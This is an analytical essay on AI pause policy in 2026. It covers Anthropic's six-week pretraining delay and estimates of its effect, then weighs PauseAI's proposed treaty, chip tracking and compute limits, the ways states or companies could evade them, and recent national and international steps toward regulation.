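By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was publicly warning that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). It said a real pause would need several major companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

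On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, so it now had to consider its shareholders as well as its rivals.

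*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be moving on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it. No public information settles the question. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and they would be better placed to judge.

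The only available estimate suggests that the six-week delay also did little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had run the delay through its model of AI progress. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later, about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. The group thought this was slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic held back one training run but continued the rest of its research.

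A less conspicuous measure would have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimated that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

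These figures measure time, which was only part of the purpose. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the world may be safer even though dangerous models arrive on almost the same date, and the forecast does not account for that. The forecast also has wide error margins and comes from a simulation of a process nobody has yet seen.

Read strictly, Meindertsma's statement that no individual company can be expected to pause voluntarily is no longer entirely true. In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading lab, put off training its next large model, at some disadvantage to itself and without waiting for its rivals to agree. PauseAI's more careful claim that companies will not give up their competitive advantage by pausing "for a long time" still holds, as does his main argument. By his account, OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for seven months and the race continued.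 Anthropic's delay was also far short of the pause he wants, because it was set at only weeks and the company continued its other research. It is impossible to tell from this episode what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its leading position.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a promise to stop alone, but the company would decide when it applied. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, showed why a lab might never decide to stop. Suppose it thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, and 60 percent if a rival does. Even though a 20 percent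 chance of disaster is appalling, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely by the lab's own estimate, and its rivals can reason the same way.

Amodei argues that voluntary action spreads. He wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and believes it is a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure, though he accepts that the pressure is real. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and it would be stronger if another lab now delayed a training run to match Anthropic's delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails. However, agreeing that everyone needs rules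 is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its own training.

In the Netherlands, Amodei's September appeal had already met with suspicion. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, a professor of AI and robot law, compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which the countries that had the weapons told everyone else not to develop them. He distrusted the American companies, which he thought wanted to keep everything under their own control, according to NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic*. Lode Lauwaert, a professor of the philosophy of technology, thought a pause on the most advanced systems would be a good idea and was fairly hopeful about a global treaty.

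The November essay gives some support to both sides of the 2023 debate. Ortutay reported that the laws Amodei asked for included one "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. That is close to the rule Anthropic had set for itself in 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. Hubinger had hoped that labs would try out such rules and governments would then make them compulsory. Anthropic was now asking for that, though it had already decided that it could not keep the rule alone.

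## His call for a binding international pause, and the objections to it

### From a summit to a training permit

Meindertsma wants governments to decide together when AI development stops and when it resumes. He has mostly left the details to PauseAI's treaty proposal. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI proposes that national leaders agree on a treaty at a summit and that every UN member state sign it. The treaty would set up an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

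A developer would apply to the agency before training a model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee that it was safe, so these models would never get a permit if the alignment problem were never solved. The agency would oversee training runs, and the developer would need another approval, based on tests for dangerous abilities, before releasing the model. To catch anyone training without permission, inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, follow payments and encourage whistleblowers.

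The 1 billion figure is only an example, but it fits poorly with Meindertsma's assurance that smaller models would stay legal. Many models that run on an ordinary laptop exceed that figure, so their successors would be legal only with the agency's permission.

By February 2025 PauseAI had lost patience with summits, which had produced nothing legally binding. It asked for a new treaty-making process that would take less than the usual several years and that no single country could veto. It also said that the United States and China must take part and that every country needs to support the result. These demands are hard to reconcile because a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, so a country that couldn't block the treaty could still refuse to join and train whatever AI systems it likes.

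A version dated April 2026 calls the body the AI Safety Agency. It also gives a large enough coalition of countries a veto over the deployment of a safe superhuman AI, including over what PauseAI calls "the values instilled in it". This addresses the question Meindertsma and Barten raised in TIME about whose wishes such a system would follow.

### Chips as uranium

Meindertsma argues that governments could enforce a pause because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that basically one company, TSMC of Taiwan, produces them, and that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines TSMC needs. He would let these companies keep operating but monitor their sales and supervise the buyers, as happens when a country acquires equipment for enriching uranium. Buyers could have the chips on condition that they did not use them to build models that were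 too powerful or too large. He reasoned that governments could probably prevent superintelligence because it is probably harder to build than a nuclear bomb, and "we can prevent countries from making nuclear bombs".

Meindertsma is right about the supply chain except on one point. He said that a single other company basically makes the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list three in *How to Catch a GPU*: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They confirm that ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. They think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Neither is a neutral observer, since Barten sits on PauseAI's board and Koopmanschap has written a paper with Meindertsma.

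That paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes how chips could enforce a limit. Under offline licensing, each chip can perform a set number of calculations, then stops or slows down severely until an authority issues a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the chip has no internet connection. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a well-funded owner might be able to tamper with it. Sealed hardware that counts calculations would be harder to defeat but take several years to develop. An owner could also evade a limit on each chip by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

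The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the IAEA uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran, but also that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. North Korea has since built nuclear weapons, so Meindertsma's claim about preventing bombs holds for most countries but not all. They also point out that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year, and that these are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. A single failure might also do more harm with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived North Korea having the bomb, but Meindertsma believes that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

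### Which models the limits would catch

The 2024 proposal counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any of three tests: more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or abilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's. FLOP here means the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A standard estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses to compare models, is

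training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction and about four when training works out how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and is nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the formula uses the smaller number. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the limit.

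| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10¹² parameters | No | No |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Already caught | Depends on a forecast |

Only the test of abilities could stop DeepSeek-V3, and somebody would have to apply it before the model existed. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* concedes that this is tricky. The same difficulty had led Meindertsma to prefer a simple threshold. The February 2025 revision made the test more precise by replacing GPT-4 as the standard with a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The finished DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 percent, so an accurate forecast would have caught it. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rule would have an incentive to forecast a score below 86 percent.

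A lower compute limit would depend less on forecasts. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with limits of 10²¹, 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, any of which would have covered DeepSeek-V3. The paper also notes disagreement about whether to count only the initial training or also later improvements and the computing done when people use the model. The formula leaves out the last two, which can make a model much more capable.

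### Rule-breakers and hidden chips

Greenberg raised the most familiar objection with Meindertsma, that the least responsible developers would ignore a pause and catch up or pull ahead. Meindertsma agreed that this would happen if governments carried out a pause carelessly, and offered chip tracking as the answer. PauseAI goes further than he did, accepting that countries may have to punish a state that breaks the treaty with economic sanctions or, in extreme cases, military force. The threat of punishment would deter some governments, but enforcing the treaty could start a war.

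Tracking sales works best for chips that have not yet been made. Chips already in use are harder to account for, and Koopmanschap and Barten report figures on them from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Using public sources, Epoch AI located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Governments with inspectors and intelligence services could find more, and most owners would presumably declare their chips when the treaty began.

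Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but they may miss a smaller one. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that speed. By a rough calculation, 10,000 of them would then reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and half as many would take two months. A facility small enough to escape satellites could therefore break the treaty within three months, using less than a thousandth of the world's AI chips. PauseAI's statement that the physical infrastructure for training a large model is hard to hide is true of the giant data centres that frontier labs use, but not of the smallest one that could exceed its limit.

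Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Their comparison of eight treaty proposals lists no measure for finding them in the paper Meindertsma co-wrote, though that paper mentions satellite and energy monitoring as possibilities. PauseAI's own list is better because it includes whistleblowers and financial investigators, who may find a facility that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above.

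### When training gets cheaper

PauseAI expects that people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware, and chip tracking would not help much then. The group therefore wants to limit the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, advances in computer hardware. In 2024 it compared a ban on publishing algorithms to bans on illegal pornography. In 2026 it cited biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked well. PauseAI admits that software is harder to trace than hardware.

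Meindertsma has not offered a solution of his own in the interviews. He told Greenberg that chip controls could keep rogue actors from the hardware "currently required" to train dangerous models, which leaves open what happens if those requirements change. The paper he co-wrote suggests that experts should regularly lower the compute limit, using broad tests to detect when new models match older ones with less compute. This keeps the rule up to date but makes it harder to enforce, because each reduction extends it to smaller, less visible facilities.

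So compute governance will probably work only for a limited time. That is compatible with one of Meindertsma's aims, which was to give safety researchers more time, but much less so with a pause that lasts as long as it takes to make AI safe. If the safety research takes longer than the controls last, governments would have to police ideas and ordinary computers, or give up the pause before its conditions were met.

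### A pause that goes wrong

Karnofsky worried that campaigners who asked for a full pause would get a partial one. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build more chips. When the ban ended, perhaps because the public thought the campaigners had raised a false alarm, progress could be much faster than before and the race between countries more intense. Poorly enforced rules could also stop cautious developers while reckless ones continued.

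Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*, quantified one part of this. If the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers could use all of it on the day the pause ends. PauseAI calls this a serious concern and would also pause relevant hardware improvements. It adds that the pause should not be lifted until AI is safe, including on the newer hardware. That answers the objection to a complete pause that ends as planned, but Karnofsky's objection was about an incomplete pause that ends for political reasons, and it remains unanswered.

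PauseAI largely agrees with its critics on this. It expects politicians to compromise, and it says that a national pause or a badly enforced international one might be worse than no pause. Its proposed remedy is to be "consistent and clear in our communications about what we want". That is weak protection against such a large danger, because a campaign group has little control over what a legislature does with its demands.

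Clear conditions for resuming would make an accidental or premature end less likely, but the proposal still lacks them, as Meindertsma acknowledged to Greenberg. Karnofsky's condition is easier to apply than "provably safe". He would have let developers take a limited step once it was clear that the step carried a negligible risk of catastrophe, and then had them stop again before the next. PauseAI's plan to approve some training runs during the pause could work similarly if the agency accepted less than a guarantee of safety.

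Belrose also objected that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Meindertsma's openness to a single, democratically controlled developer does not answer this objection. PauseAI is warier of that idea than he was, and says it does not propose to centralise development, because one organisation would be a single point of failure. But an agency that never builds a model could still hold great power if it can inspect any data centre, switch off chips and call for sanctions. The new veto for coalitions of countries limits what governments can do with a finished superintelligence, but does not limit the inspectors. Meindertsma does not reply to this point in either interview.

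### Could one country start?

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the group does not expect any single company or country to pause. Yet in its proposal, the group says that individual countries "can and should" act right now, especially the United States or even California alone. The two statements are compatible if the first is a forecast and the second a demand. But PauseAI is still asking for a national pause, which its own list of risks describes as a possible disaster.

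A national law could do more than Meindertsma's argument suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so a US law could impose the same limit on all three and end the race among them, though the pressure from foreign developers would remain. Karnofsky feared partial pauses, but he thought, with very low confidence, that a moratorium passed by Congress would probably be good even without signs of international enforcement, because of the signal it would send. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and enforcement was patchy.

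The American government has shown that it can stop a company quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability. The suspension lasted several weeks and concerned the use of finished models, and a government would need different powers to stop a company from training a new one.

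Existing laws on safety policies are weaker than a pause. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers can change the framework if they publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to its current framework but doesn't set the commitments in it. It permits revisions like Anthropic's in February, which weakened the company's own policy.

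The European Union's AI Act sets duties that a company cannot rewrite. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure PauseAI uses, counts as posing systemic risk. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that does not comply and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the act does not ban training above the threshold, and it mainly applies to models that companies offer in Europe. It therefore only partly addresses Meindertsma's complaint that rules on release let dangerous models be built.

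In Washington, comprehensive rules were still only proposals in mid-2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework and two members of Congress, one from each party, had a draft bill. Companies also support some rules and oppose others. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

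Labs could also make an agreement among themselves. When Greenberg asked whether OpenAI and DeepMind should work together more to reduce competition, Meindertsma said it would probably be "a huge, huge improvement". As in the game with two labs, whether such an agreement would hold without penalties depends on what a lab gains by racing alone. Each lab would also need a way to check that the other had stopped.

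American competition law makes this harder. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a signed pact to limit training would presumably carry more legal risk. A company has a much better defence if the law orders it to slow down, so there is a practical reason for binding rules even if the labs can be trusted.

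### Moves toward an agreement in 2026

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the frontier and calls for an international effort to develop them. The statement commits neither the signatories nor their employers to anything, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". But a treaty would need much the same tools, so the statement helps Meindertsma's cause even though it doesn't call for the binding pause he wants.

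Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected slowing down, telling an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". His remark supports Meindertsma's prediction that no country will stop alone. It is a weaker argument against a treaty, which would require China to stop too. PauseAI disputes the assumption that China would refuse.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to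 Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. An incident channel could help in a crisis, but nothing made public from either meeting limits what a company may train.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The plan, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is not binding so far. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so British developers may not face new duties at home until after the compact.

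In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a more detailed treaty than PauseAI's, with compute limits, chip tracking and a ban on some kinds of research. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.
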